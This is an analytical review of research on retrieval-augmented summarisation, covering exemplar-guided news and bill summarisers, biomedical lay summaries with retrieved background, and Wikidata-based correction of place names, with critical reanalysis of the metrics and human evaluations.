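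*GSum* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared retrieved summaries with three kinds of guidance drawn from the source document: highlighted sentences, keywords, and short subject–relation–object statements. The model encoded the guidance separately and attended to it before the source at each step of generation. On CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset, using five retrieved summaries lowered ROUGE-1 from 41.58 to 40.88. The training method may partly explain the drop. In training, the model was given the summaries closest to the reference summary, but at test time no reference was available, so the system retrieved summaries by comparing articles. The model was therefore trained to rely on better examples than it received at test time. When the test examples were also chosen using the reference, ROUGE-1 reached 43.69.

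### How RetrievalSum works

An, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *RetrievalSum*, put more effort into both finding exemplars and using them. Their system works in five steps.

1. Coarse ranking. An extractive model picks out the most important sentences of the source. The system computes ROUGE between these sentences and every summary in the training set, and keeps the 100 highest-scoring summaries.
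2. Dense retrieval. A neural network turns the source and the 100 candidates into vectors and selects the closest three or five, depending on how long the dataset's summaries are.
3. Joining. The system appends the exemplars to the source, with separators between them.
4. Group alignment. The model adds the same learned vector to the first sentence of every exemplar and to the first sentence of its own summary, another to all the second sentences, and so on. When it writes its second sentence, it can then attend to how other summaries continue at that point.
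5. ROUGE credit. While writing, the system keeps several partial summaries and extends the best of them, a procedure called beam search. Partial summaries that resemble an exemplar get a bonus.

To train the retriever in step 2, An and colleagues ranked the candidates by ROUGE against the reference summary and treated the top eight as positive examples. The contrastive loss is

L = Σⱼ −log [ exp(sⱼ⁺/τ) / ( exp(sⱼ⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

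Here sⱼ⁺ is the cosine similarity between the source and the j-th positive candidate, sᵢ⁻ is the source's similarity to the i-th negative candidate, and τ is a constant, set to 0.1, that magnifies the differences. With one positive candidate at a similarity of 0.8 and one negative at 0.6, the fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the similarities were swapped, the loss would be 2.13. Training therefore moves the source's vector towards summaries worded like its own reference, without testing whether any candidate is true of the source.

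The bonus in step 5 for a partial summary c, after k words or parts of words, is

credit = ROUGE(c, E) · g(k), where g(k) = exp(1 − l/k) if k > l, and 0 otherwise

E is the exemplar the model attends to most, and l sets how long the system waits before giving any bonus. The system adds the bonus to the average log-probability of the partial summary. This favours partial summaries that share words with a summary of a different document, whether or not the source supports those words. Only the model's own probabilities count against an unsupported phrase.

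### Where the ROUGE gains come from

The table gives ROUGE-1 for BART with and without the whole RetrievalSum method.

| Dataset | BART | With exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 46.20 | 50.86 | +4.66 |
| BillSum (bills in the US Congress) | 51.80 | 56.26 | +4.46 |
| PubMed (scientific papers) | 43.60 | 45.21 | +1.61 |
| Reddit (social media posts) | 31.00 | 32.38 | +1.38 |
| XSum (news) | 41.05 | 41.82 | +0.77 |
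| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.93 | 42.91 | −0.02 |

The gains were largest for bills and meetings, whose summaries follow a set form, and smallest for news. An and colleagues attribute the small gains on news to its more flexible style and the lack of close connections between articles. On BillSum, removing only ROUGE credit, the rule that rewards shared wording, reduced the score to 53.23, so about two thirds of the gain depended on it.

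ROUGE can rise substantially in this way without any change in accuracy. Suppose a generated summary and its reference each have 50 words. If the model learns to open with "amends the internal revenue code to allow", and the reference opens the same way, those seven words can add 14 points, while getting the size of a tax credit wrong lowers the score by 2.

Testing random exemplars is useful because a randomly chosen summary can match the facts of the source only by luck. On SSN, a collection of scientific papers, An and colleagues found that random abstracts still raised ROUGE above that of the model without exemplars. They suggest that even a bad exemplar from the same field helps with the format. In Re3Sum, random templates instead lowered ROUGE-1 to 32.60, from 35.01 without templates. This difference would make sense if exemplars mainly help with form, because most abstracts go from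 problem to method to results, while random headlines have little in common.

### What human readers found

An and colleagues also had three annotators score summaries of 50 bills on a scale of 1 to 5. To score style, the annotators referred to good examples that the researchers had selected.

| | Faithfulness | Style | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.05 | 4.13 | 3.84 | 4.36 |
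| BERT with exemplars | 3.95 | 4.54 | 4.02 | 4.50 |
| BART | 4.35 | 4.46 | 3.98 | 4.52 |
| BART with exemplars | 4.37 | 4.72 | 4.15 | 4.63 |
| Human-written | 4.86 | 4.92 | 4.68 | 4.80 |

With BART, example summaries closed more than half of the gap in style between the model and the human writers, but almost none of the gap in faithfulness. A difference of 0.02 amounts to about three rating points over 150 ratings. With BERT, faithfulness fell slightly. An and colleagues found no significant change in faithfulness, though a modest change could easily go undetected in a study of 50 bills.

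BERT without exemplars scored best on FactCC. But FactCC passed only 32.9% of the human-written references, which the annotators had rated 4.86 for faithfulness, so its ranking is not good evidence against exemplars. FactCC was trained on news articles, which may be why it fails on legislation.

The best evidence that exemplars improve faithfulness comes from GSum. Dou and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to rate summaries of 100 news articles for factual correctness, from 1 to 3. Retrieved summaries raised the average from 2.117 to 2.310, a statistically significant gain, even though they had lowered ROUGE. However, the other kinds of guidance scored about the same, between 2.303 and 2.393. Summaries of other articles are unlikely to be as informative as statements extracted from the article itself, so part of the gain may come from the extra encoder and attention layer that all four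 guided models had and the baseline lacked. Dou and colleagues don't report a test with random or empty guidance, which would have helped to settle this. The crowdworkers may also have scored some summaries higher just because they read better.

### Slots to fill

One of the bills in BillSum offers parents a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the education and training of a disabled child. The credit shrinks by $500 for every $1,000 of income above $150,000. Summaries of other tax bills can show the model that it should mention the maximum and the income limit, but not what those amounts are. Any amounts they contain belong to other bills. For example, one of the three exemplars retrieved for this bill had a maximum credit of $500.

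In an example from An and colleagues, BART without exemplars began in the middle of a definition and then confused the credit's maximum with its reduction, limiting the credit to $3,000 for each $1,000 of income over the threshold. With exemplars, it opened with the standard phrase about amending the tax code, named the credit, and got both rules right. This supports the best argument for exemplars, which is that a model that starts with a standard opening then has to state what the bill does. An and colleagues call such openings "prompts" and say they usually come just before the key idea. The higher informativeness scores fit this explanation. A model that attends to the right passage may also misread it less often.

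But the improved summary continued with an instruction for the Treasury secretary to report on the credit's effect on "the recruitment and training of qualified child victims". Neither the human summary nor the printed part of the bill has any such provision. The first exemplar, about foster children, ends with instructions to a government department, so the model may have reproduced that pattern with an invented instruction.

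Something similar happened with an XSum article about the runner Mo Farah. Without exemplars, BART credited him with a relay medal. With retrieved exemplars about other athletes and teams who had "missed out" on something, it correctly reported that Farah came second in the 5,000 metres. But it added that he had missed a fifth gold medal, whereas the journalist wrote that he had missed a fifth distance double in a row. In both cases the exemplars led the model to the main point but also gave it a template with a detail to fill in, which it got wrong.

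The model can also copy details directly from the retrieved summary. In one GSum example, the article was about Nathan Dailo, a father from Sydney who gets his baby to sleep by stroking his face with tissue paper. The system retrieved a summary about a photographer in Dorset who soothes newborn babies. The new summary began with a "mother-of-two from sydney" who "has won an award in studio children photography". With a different example summary, about a father who posted a video of his son's tooth, the same model summarised the article without such mistakes.

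*Non-Parametric Memory Guidance for Multi-Document Summarization* (Baud and Aussem, 2023) presents a model that can copy words directly from retrieved summaries, which makes this kind of leak easier. In preliminary tests on writing the related-work sections of scientific papers, the model scored 30.6 on ROUGE-1, compared with 32.4 for BART without retrieval. The paper doesn't measure faithfulness.

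### When the exemplar is about the same event

Retrieved summaries sometimes contain evidence. In *Training Data is More Valuable than You Think*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method, REINA, which finds the five most similar training documents with BM25 and appends their summaries to the source. With BART-large, ROUGE-1 on XSum rose from 44.7 to 46.5.

In one REINA example, the article is about the England cricket team's tour of Bangladesh, and the reference summary reports that Eoin Morgan and Alex Hales had opted out over security concerns. REINA retrieved a summary of another article in which the stand-in captain, Jos Buttler, said that Morgan and Hales were still part of the group despite not touring. This summary gives the model both names and the fact that the two players did not tour. Under the definitions used so far, it is both a retrieved passage and an exemplar,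 so it can count towards evidence support. It could also raise factuality, since XSum's reference summaries often contain true details that the articles lack.

This advantage may be smaller in practice. Buttler spoke after the two players had withdrawn, so his remarks were probably published after the article being summarised. A system summarising that day's news could not have retrieved them.

REINA's largest gain was on patents, where ROUGE-1 rose from 44.9 to 60.7. A jump of that size suggests that many of the test patents had close relatives in the training set, with abstracts the model could largely reuse. Reusing an abstract would help if the two inventions were the same, but it would mislead readers if they differed in one important respect. REINA also cut each source to 600 tokens to make room for the exemplars, while the baseline could read 1,024, so it read less of each long patent.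 Wang, Xu and colleagues scored the summaries only with ROUGE, so their results don't show whether the reused text was accurate.

The same problem arises with the AMI meetings. An and colleagues point out that decisions from an earlier meeting are useful background for summarising the next one. But all the meetings are about designing a remote control, and several teams took part, so a retrieved summary may record a different team's decisions.

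### Retrieved examples for large language models

A large language model can use exemplars without further training if the user puts a few documents and their summaries in the prompt before the new document. This is called in-context learning. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on shortening single sentences, using models that are now old. With Llama-2-13b, ROUGE-1 was 66.8 without examples, 75.2 with eight random examples and 78.7 with the eight most similar ones. Random examples therefore gave about 70% of the gain that similar ones did.

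Much of that gain came from length. Without examples, Llama's summaries were far too long. When Do and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo examples with five-word summaries, it wrote 6.8 words on average, and with 20-word summaries it wrote 16.3. But on two datasets that call for longer summaries, examples from a collection of short summaries made Llama cut far too much. Do and colleagues' method selects examples of varied lengths, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

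The choice of examples also affected which information the summary included. One source sentence stated that child mortality rates were dropping but still high in some parts of the world. Llama kept the first half with one set of examples and the second half with another. Both summaries are faithful to the sentence, but they leave opposite impressions. The reference has only the first half, so ROUGE penalises the second summary for its emphasis.

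Do and colleagues had people rate conciseness and informativeness, but not faithfulness. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) also found that more examples usually improved ROUGE and BERTScore, but these metrics compare a summary with a reference rather than with its source, so they provide no direct evidence that retrieved examples make a large language model more faithful.

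These models also make different errors, so exemplars now have to correct a different problem than they did in 2021. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorted the hallucinations in model-written summaries by hand and found that 83% of those by the stronger models were intrinsic and only 17% were extrinsic, nearly the reverse of the pattern in BART's summaries of XSum. An example that teaches a model to leave out background would therefore address only the less common extrinsic errors. To reduce the intrinsic ones, it would have to make the model read the source more accurately, as seemed to happen with the tax credit.

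Testing whether retrieved example summaries improve accuracy would require more than one automatic metric. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason before it answers, lowered GPT-4.1's average AlignScore over eight datasets from 72.2 to 60.9, while its average SummaC score changed little, from 34.1 to 33.0. A prompt change that adds no facts can therefore affect the two metrics very differently, so a change in one of them after adding example summaries would be hard to interpret.

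### Finding the key point in the source instead

If a good exemplar helps mainly by leading the model to the key point, a system could get the same benefit by marking that point in the source. In GSum, highlighted source sentences gave a ROUGE-1 of 43.78 and a faithfulness rating of 2.393, against 40.88 and 2.310 for retrieved summaries. Because highlighted sentences come from the source, they also can't introduce details from another document, such as a different person's photography award.

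Researchers have tried the same approach on conversations, where the important remarks are often scattered. *An Exploratory Study on Long Dialogue Summarization* (2021) describes systems that use keyword search to select at most 10% of the utterances and summarise only those. Silva (2024), in *Dialogue Summarization with Retrieval-Augmented Transformers*, trained a dense retriever to choose the relevant turns of everyday dialogues, which a version of BART summarised. Keeping the best 75% of the turns gave a ROUGE-1 of 39.29, close to the 39.19 for whole dialogues, and keeping half gave 38.06.

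When GPT-4 chose the turns, the score rose to 41.83. But GPT-4 could see the reference summary, so this oracle retrieval shows only what a much better retriever might achieve. Even the turns it chose contained only 42.5% of the words in the reference summaries, compared with 50.4% for the full dialogues.

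## Does retrieved background knowledge make lay summaries of research more accurate?

Exemplars and highlighted sentences can help a summariser present what the source contains, but a lay summary also needs material that the source leaves out. Researchers write for colleagues who already know what the disease is and why anyone studies it, so outside knowledge ought to help most in lay summaries. *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an abstract that opens with reports of Zika virus RNA in breast milk. The lay summary by the abstract's authors opens with the outbreak in Brazil four years earlier, which the quoted part of the abstract doesn't mention.

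### CELLS and the Marburg error

Guo and colleagues built CELLS, a collection that pairs 62,886 abstracts from 12 biomedical journals with lay summaries by the papers' authors or other experts. To find background explanations added in the summaries, a program matched summary sentences to abstract sentences that shared words with them, and treated unmatched summary sentences as likely additions. This gave 47,157 pairs of short passages for training a model to write background. Two annotators checked 250 of these pairs and found outside information in 62.8%. Of those, 76.4% gave a motivation (such as how common a disease is), 38.2% gave a definition and 10.8% gave an example, so a dictionary could supply only part of what these summaries add.

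The researchers tried two kinds of retrieval with BART. One looked up definitions, either of medical terms in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical vocabulary, or of three keywords in Wikipedia. The other used dense retrieval to find five passages among 21 million 100-word pieces of Wikipedia and the RAG-Sequence formula to combine them. Because BART's input was limited to 1,024 tokens, they tried retrieval only on background passages and single sentences, not on whole summaries.

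For background passages, both kinds of Wikipedia retrieval raised BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference by the similarity of their word vectors. ROUGE rose slightly with definition retrieval but did not rise with passage retrieval. Passage retrieval also gave the best results of any BART version on three automatic measures of readability. A later revision of the paper added GPT-4 and Llama 2. When given Wikipedia definitions, these models wrote text that was easier to read but less similar to the references than what they wrote with either prompt without retrieval.

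Guo and colleagues conclude that retrieval improved quality and simplicity "while maintaining factual correctness", but the evidence for correctness is thin. Twelve people with degrees but no biomedical training rated four examples on a scale of 1 to 4, and they generally preferred the generated explanations to those written by experts. Guo and colleagues concede that non-experts struggle to judge whether such text is factual.

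The printed outputs show the kind of text those raters had to judge. One abstract states only that Marburg virus disease is lethal, with fatality rates up to 90%. With retrieved passages, BART wrote that Marburg virus "is the causative agent of Ebola virus disease". The two viruses belong to the same family but cause different diseases, so the search may have found a passage about the wrong one. With Wikipedia definitions, BART wrote that mosquitoes transmit Marburg virus, which is also false. GPT-4 with definitions wrote that Zika "affects a protein-coding gene in a species called Drosophila melanogaster", a fruit fly, presumably because the keyword lookup returned an entry for a fly gene. When asked to add explanations without retrieved text, GPT-4 correctly wrote that Zika had drawn attention through its return to the Americas in 2015 and 2016.

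These sentences are fluent, and a lay reader has no reason to doubt them. They are also hand-picked examples, so they can't show how often retrieval caused or prevented errors.

### Four knowledge sources and almost no change

*Background Knowledge Grounding for Readable, Relevant, and Factual Biomedical Lay Summaries* (Rosati, 2023) tested retrieval on complete summaries of full papers. Rosati's four-step method used the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), a relative of BART that accepts up to 16,384 tokens.

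1. Take each sentence in the first 1,024 tokens of the paper, roughly the abstract, as a query.
2. Use BM25 to find the best match for each sentence in a collection of scientific abstracts, in English Wikipedia or in Simple English Wikipedia. For the fourth source, UMLS, recognise the medical terms and fetch their definitions.
3. Rerank all these passages by how well they fit the opening of the paper.
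4. Give the model the first 8,192 tokens of the paper, followed by up to 8,192 tokens of the best passages.

Rosati trained LED on 29,119 papers from the PLOS journals and eLife, which publish lay summaries, and tested it on 1,617 more. The table shows the main comparison. BARTScore is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the paper, so values nearer zero are better. The grade level estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs, based only on word and sentence length.

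| Input to LED | ROUGE-1 | SummaC | BARTScore | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens of the paper | 45.01 | 21.37 | −2.21 | 15.51 |
| The same, plus passages from all four sources | 45.31 | 21.36 | −2.28 | 15.42 |
| About 16,000 tokens of the paper, no passages | 45.35 | 21.34 | −2.22 | 15.32 |

The gain of 0.30 in ROUGE-1 is tiny and can be achieved without outside knowledge. In the last row, a model given more of the paper in the extra space did as well on ROUGE-1 and better on grade level. When Rosati used one source at a time, ROUGE-1 fell slightly below the baseline, to between 44.51 and 44.70. He also added the paper's authors, title and year to the retrieved text because many reference summaries name the first author, which gave retrieval a small advantage unrelated to background knowledge.

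A trained model can learn to ignore passages that rarely help it match a reference, so Rosati also tried GPT-3.5 without training it. The passages had a larger effect this time, mostly for the worse. Retrieval lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.66 to between 36.40 and 39.41, and BARTScore from −3.08 to −3.35 or lower. Retrieving from UMLS and Simple English Wikipedia lowered the grade level from 14.15 to about 13.4, but also gave the two lowest ROUGE-1 scores.

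Rosati concludes that outside knowledge "does not improve factuality", but he gives a good reason to doubt this. His metrics compared each summary only with the original paper, so they had the bias against true additions that You and Guo later measured. The retrieved text may also have been irrelevant or wrong, and the scores can't distinguish that problem from the metrics' bias. SummaC adds little, because its scores stayed between 21.17 and 21.37 for every version of LED that Rosati trained, a range so narrow that similar scores are almost no evidence about truthfulness. The experiment does establish that the retrieved passages didn't bring LED's summaries noticeably closer to what human experts wrote.

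### A gain that depends on the baseline

A year later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm*, reported a 10% improvement in factual accuracy on papers from the same journals. BioLaySumm, an annual competition in biomedical lay summarisation, drew 53 teams in 2024, and their system came 11th (Goldsack, Scarton and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task*).

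LED first generates a draft summary, which the system uses as a query to search Wikipedia. A neural reranker chooses among the results. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards a target readability r*, using a reward that depends on the distance between r* and the summary's readability R(y). The published reward formula, 1 − exp(−(R(y) − r*)² / 2σ²), is zero when the summary hits the target and grows as it moves away. This would train the model to move away from the target readability, so the formula is probably a misprint.

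The 10% figure compares the full system with Gemini 1.0 Pro alone. The paper's results, averaged over the two sets of journals, allow other comparisons.

| System | AlignScore | SummaC | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 72.02 | 67.23 | 12.84 |
| LED with BM25 retrieval | 65.47 | 64.06 | 13.58 |
| LED with retrieval and reranker | 65.23 | 64.24 | 13.60 |
| Full system | 69.89 | 66.68 | 12.70 |
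| Gemini | 63.68 | 48.89 | 16.04 |
| Gemini with retrieval and reranker | 65.66 | 57.35 | 10.46 |

The full system scored 69.89 on AlignScore, 9.8% higher than Gemini's 63.68. But the system is built on LED, which scored 72.02 without retrieval or reinforcement learning, so it scored 3% lower than the model it started from. The 20% readability gain reported in the abstract is also relative to Gemini, since the full system's grade level was 21% lower than Gemini's but only 1% lower than LED's.

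Gemini was also an unusually weak baseline on eLife, where its ROUGE-1 was 22.60, compared with 44.67 on PLOS. Its apparent benefit from retrieval came entirely from eLife, where AlignScore rose from 53.19 to 62.91. On PLOS, where plain Gemini performed normally, AlignScore fell from 74.18 to 68.40. Ji and colleagues also used Gemini to rewrite another model's drafts, so retrieval may not be the only difference between the plain and retrieval-augmented results.

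The text also does not match the table. According to the text, the full system improves SummaC to 78.45 from plain LED's 73.44. In the table, 78.45 is the system's AlignScore on PLOS, below LED's 81.68, and its SummaC there is 72.97, below LED's 74.34.

Adding BM25 retrieval to LED, the cleanest test of retrieval, lowered AlignScore by 6.55 points. That drop does not necessarily mean that the summaries became less true. If a ten-sentence summary averages 72.02, adding one sentence that scores zero lowers the average to 720.2 / 11 = 65.47, the same score that LED got with retrieval. The added sentence could be the Marburg error or a correct explanation of what a gene is. Ji and colleagues did not have anyone read the summaries to find out, and they list the lack of human evaluation among their limitations.

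### Knowledge graphs and two human judges

Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Biomedical Lay Summarisation with External Knowledge Graphs*, had people read the summaries. For each of 4,828 eLife papers, they built a knowledge graph, a network that links the medical concepts in each section to one another and to their UMLS definitions and types. The UMLS definitions suited lay readers fairly well, with an average grade level of 10.55, compared with 10.92 for eLife's lay summaries and 15.57 for the abstracts.

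The researchers gave this knowledge to Longformer, the same model as LED, in three ways. The simplest placed definitions of the abstract's concepts before the article text. The other two turned the graph into vectors. One merged these vectors with the model's representation of the article, and the other let the model attend to them at every step of writing. All three raised ROUGE-1 by about one point, from 47.23 to between 48.10 and 48.58.

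Two specialists in language processing then read the summaries of five papers and marked whether a layperson would understand each sentence and whether it was correct according to the article.

| | Readable | Correct | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 78.1% | 61.0% | −2.56 |
| With definitions in the text | 96.9% | 68.5% | −2.45 |
| With the graph merged into the article | 97.0% | 56.0% | −2.35 |
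| With attention to the graph | 95.7% | 63.8% | −2.48 |

This is the strongest evidence that background knowledge makes lay summaries easier to understand. For example, the plain model described slow wave sleep as "periods of alternating periods of slow and fast sleep", while the version with graph attention described rhythmic waves of electrical activity in the brain.

None of the differences in correctness was statistically significant. Each system wrote only about 70 sentences, so the margin of error on a difference between two systems is around 16 percentage points, and a useful improvement or a serious loss could go unnoticed. Goldsack and colleagues say that their methods improve readability without significantly compromising correctness, which is fair but doesn't prove that correctness stayed the same.

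BARTScore results did not match the judges' ratings. Scores improved with all three methods, and most with the merged graph. That version scored better than the human-written summaries (−2.39), yet the judges gave it the lowest share of correct sentences.

A sentence can also become clearer and still be wrong. According to one of the improved explanations of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, copies of each chromosome are "exchanged between the newly formed cells". Both judges marked this explanation as readable, but chromosomes swap segments with their partners before the cell divides, and the new cells don't exchange chromosomes.

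### The 2025 competition

BioLaySumm 2025 looks like a direct test, with one subtask for systems that used only the paper and another for systems that had to add outside knowledge. In *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude that retrieval was particularly effective, and that the top two teams in the second subtask achieved "7–9% factuality gains" over baselines without retrieval.

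Their leaderboard doesn't show that outside knowledge makes lay summaries more accurate. It lists no baseline for the second subtask. In the first, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.722 on AlignScore and 0.644 on SummaC without outside knowledge. Both scores were higher than those of any of the four entries that used it. Those four teams also entered the first subtask, so each team's two entries can be compared.

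| Team | AlignScore, paper only | AlignScore, with outside knowledge | SummaC, paper only | SummaC, with outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aard | 0.695 | 0.614 | 0.509 | 0.537 |
| CUTN_Bio | 0.589 | 0.689 | 0.549 | 0.507 |
| 5cNLP | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| LTRC | 0.601 | 0.378 | 0.476 | 0.429 |

(The leaderboard prints 0.549 for 5cNLP's first SummaC score, but the team's own paper has 0.455 for what appears to be the same entry.)

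One team in four improved on each metric, and none improved on both. The comparison is rough, because the PLOS test papers differed between the subtasks and some teams changed more than the retrieval. *CUTN_Bio at BioLaySumm* (Sivagnanam, Krishnu C H and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry that prompted Llama 3 to explore several lines of reasoning about the abstract, and another that extracted the paper's leading sentences and added definitions. The team's gain in AlignScore could come from the extracted sentences alone. Xiao and colleagues count LaySummX among the five systems that used external knowledge, although Lin and Yu (2025), in *LaySummX at BioLaySumm*, retrieved passages from the paper being summarised.

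The team with the highest combined factuality scores in the first subtask, 0.881 and 0.920, had experimented with inserting sentences from the article into the summary. Its summaries had a grade level of 16.45, which is difficult for most lay readers.

Two of the teams' own papers report more controlled comparisons. In *5cNLP at BioLaySumm2025*, Lossio-Ventura, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompts with and without UMLS definitions of each paper's technical terms. They used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and GPT-4.1, each with one example and with several. With the definitions, AlignScore fell in all four comparisons, but only by 0.005 to 0.021, and ROUGE rose by less than 0.004. The grade level stayed between 15.5 and 16.8, so the definitions did not make the text simpler. The team reports no significant effect and suggests that the definitions were irrelevant or insufficient,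 or that the models had already learned the information in them. The last explanation is plausible for large models, which were probably trained on many explanations of most medical terms.

Gupta and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Shared Task at Biolaysumm2025*, got a very different result with the same database and a similar Llama model. Their system, LayForge (entered in the competition as Aard), writes and simplifies a summary from the source paper alone. For the second subtask, it adds a final stage in which a tagging model picks out terms that a layperson might not know, the system looks up their definitions, and Llama rewrites the summary using these definitions. The grade level dropped from 14.56 to 11.15.

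The difference between the two results suggests that the rewriting mattered more than the definitions. 5cNLP put definitions in the prompt, which the model could use or ignore, while LayForge had the model rewrite the text once more to simplify it. Gupta and Krishnamurthy didn't test a final rewrite without definitions, which would have separated the two effects.

Their worked example supports this reading. The paper being summarised is about a rare genetic disorder that affects a process called N-glycosylation. The system retrieved a definition of muscle weakness, which most readers already understand, as a reduction in the strength of one or more muscles. It also retrieved a definition of the compound dolichol-PP-GlcNAc as something involved in the first step of N-glycosylation, but it didn't retrieve a definition of N-glycosylation itself, which readers needed. The final summary replaces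 the compound with the simpler "a crucial molecule" but never explains N-glycosylation.

LayForge's score rose on one faithfulness metric, SummaC, and fell on another, AlignScore. Gupta and Krishnamurthy interpret the rise as a sign that the summary preserves facts more clearly, and the fall as a sign that it follows the article's wording less closely. Without a human check, there is no reason to trust SummaC more than AlignScore.

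### Newer models and expert raters

Medical experts have rated retrieval more favourably in other tasks. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reports that retrieval consistently reduced hallucinations, improved factual correctness and increased clinicians' trust compared with language models alone. Those systems mostly answer clinical questions or summarise a body of literature, so without retrieval the model has to rely almost entirely on what it learned in training. A lay summariser already has the paper, so retrieval can improve only the part of the summary that the paper doesn't cover, and a strong model may have learned that material in training.

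*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested more recent models on summarising 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote every summary with and without ten retrieved research abstracts, producing 1,800 pairs. An NLI model then checked each sentence against the trial's record. Retrieval raised the share of supported sentences by 1.3 percentage points (p < 0.0001). For eight-sentence summaries, that is about one more supported sentence in every ten summaries.

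Even that may not be due to the retrieved abstracts. The prompts already prohibited information from outside the trial record, and the version with retrieval repeated this in an extra instruction, which alone could have made the models more careful. The collection also averaged fewer than two abstracts per trial, so most of the ten that a model received must usually have been about other trials. The p-value was calculated as if the 1,800 pairs were independent, although nine of them came from each trial.

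Because of the prohibition, this experiment tests a different use of background from the one in CELLS. The models could use the abstracts to understand the trial better, but they were not allowed to pass on a definition to a patient. The small gain is therefore in faithfulness and does not show whether retrieved explanations are true. Williams also had one annotator score 51 summaries written without retrieval. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with a mean score of 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), so the models were adding things despite the instruction.

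A lay summary that readers understand and like better can still be less accurate. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read three expert-written lay summaries. Each person then read three summaries that a language model had personalised after the reader asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the paper. The readers answered more comprehension questions correctly in the personalised condition and rated those summaries higher. Some of that benefit may come from the conversation with the chatbot, or from practice, since everyone read the expert summaries first. The study also found that personalisation could increase hallucination.

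Its retrieval step fetched earlier questions from the same reader or similar readers, not medical knowledge. A reader who asks what N-glycosylation is has shown that the term needs explaining, whereas the systems above have to guess. Even experts disagree about what needs explaining. When three medical annotators each chose up to ten essential terms from fifteen candidates, their selections overlapped by only 53% (the terms they shared as a proportion of all the terms they chose).

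*PERCS* (2025), a dataset of biomedical summaries for different kinds of reader, includes guidelines for medical experts who check whether added explanations are true. The experts compare each summary with the abstract and their own medical knowledge, and mark incorrect definitions, misleading synonyms and incorrect background as separate types of error. They would mark the Marburg sentence as an error whether the model retrieved it or generated it from its training, but would not penalise a correct definition. None of the comparisons of lay summaries with and without retrieved background described here used medical experts in this way. Rosati, Ji and colleagues, and the two BioLaySumm teams used automatic scores, Guo and colleagues used non-experts, and Goldsack and colleagues used specialists in language processing.

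## Can retrieved facts correct wrong names and places in a summary?

A wrong place name seems easier to fix with retrieval than a missing explanation. Dong and colleagues tested this in 2022 with T5-3B, a summariser now long outdated. Their system changed the stated location of the Plasgran fire from Oxfordshire to Cambridgeshire.

### The places Wikidata can supply

Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata for the places that XSum's reference summaries name but the articles don't. They followed links from the names in each article, such as the "historic county" link from Wimblington to Cambridgeshire, and found 31.6% of the missing places one link away. Since 59.9% of all the places were missing from the articles, following one link finds about 19% of the total. About 40% are neither in the article nor one link away. Following a second link adds only 0.4 percentage points but raises the average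 number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365.

Wikidata can therefore help with at most about a third of the missing places, and the system still has to pick the right fact out of hundreds.

### A control with random words

In their first method, Dong and colleagues wrote each fact as a short string, such as "Wimblington historic county Cambridgeshire", and added the strings to the end of the article. They trained T5 on this longer input. To test whether the content of the facts mattered, they also trained it with random words or random facts in the same position.

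| Input to T5 | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| Article alone | 43.67 | 23.71 |
| Article and random words | 44.40 | 23.72 |
| Article and random facts | 44.59 | 24.11 |
| Article and facts about its places | 44.83 | 24.15 |

Random words produced 0.73 of the 1.16-point gain in ROUGE-1, even though they contain no information about a fire in Wimblington. Random facts produced 0.92 points, so the relevance of the linked facts accounts for the remaining 0.24. On FactCC, relevance added only 0.04 points, or about five summaries in a test set of 11,334.

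Adding Wikidata facts raises the score by 1.16 points, but the two middle rows show that irrelevant text of the same kind produces most of that gain. Researchers need this comparison before they can credit a gain to the content of retrieved text. Even the remaining 0.24 points may be noise. Elsewhere, the same paper reports a score of 45.14 on XSum for T5-3B with no added text, so its two results for the plain model differ by more than the whole apparent benefit of the facts.

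The experiment was also a weak test of how much relevant facts could help. An average article had 790 facts about its places, each nearly eight tokens long, but T5's input was limited to 1,024 tokens, including the article. Most of the facts didn't fit, and those left out may often have included the one needed for the summary. FactCC also couldn't reward a correct county that came from Wikidata.

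### Masking the names and filling them in again

Dong and colleagues' second method avoids the length limit by keeping the facts outside the input. T5 writes a draft, and a program that recognises names replaces each place name with a blank. A second model then reads the article and the draft and fills in the blanks.

The second model is FILM (Fact Injected Language Model), which Verga, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge*, developed for answering questions. As it reads, it can search a "fact memory", a large table of vectors. Their preprint, *Facts as Experts* (2020), describes an early version with 1.54 million facts from Wikidata. For each blank, the model works in four steps.

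1. It turns the words around the blank into a query vector.
2. It compares the query with the keys in the memory. Each key combines a subject and a relation, such as Wimblington and "historic county".
3. It takes the value stored under the best key, here Cambridgeshire, as a vector f.
4. It mixes f with c, the vector it would have used to fill the blank from the context alone.

The mixture is

q = λ · c + (1 − λ) · f

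where λ is the model's estimate of the probability that no fact in the memory applies. The model fills the blank with the name whose vector has the largest dot product with q.

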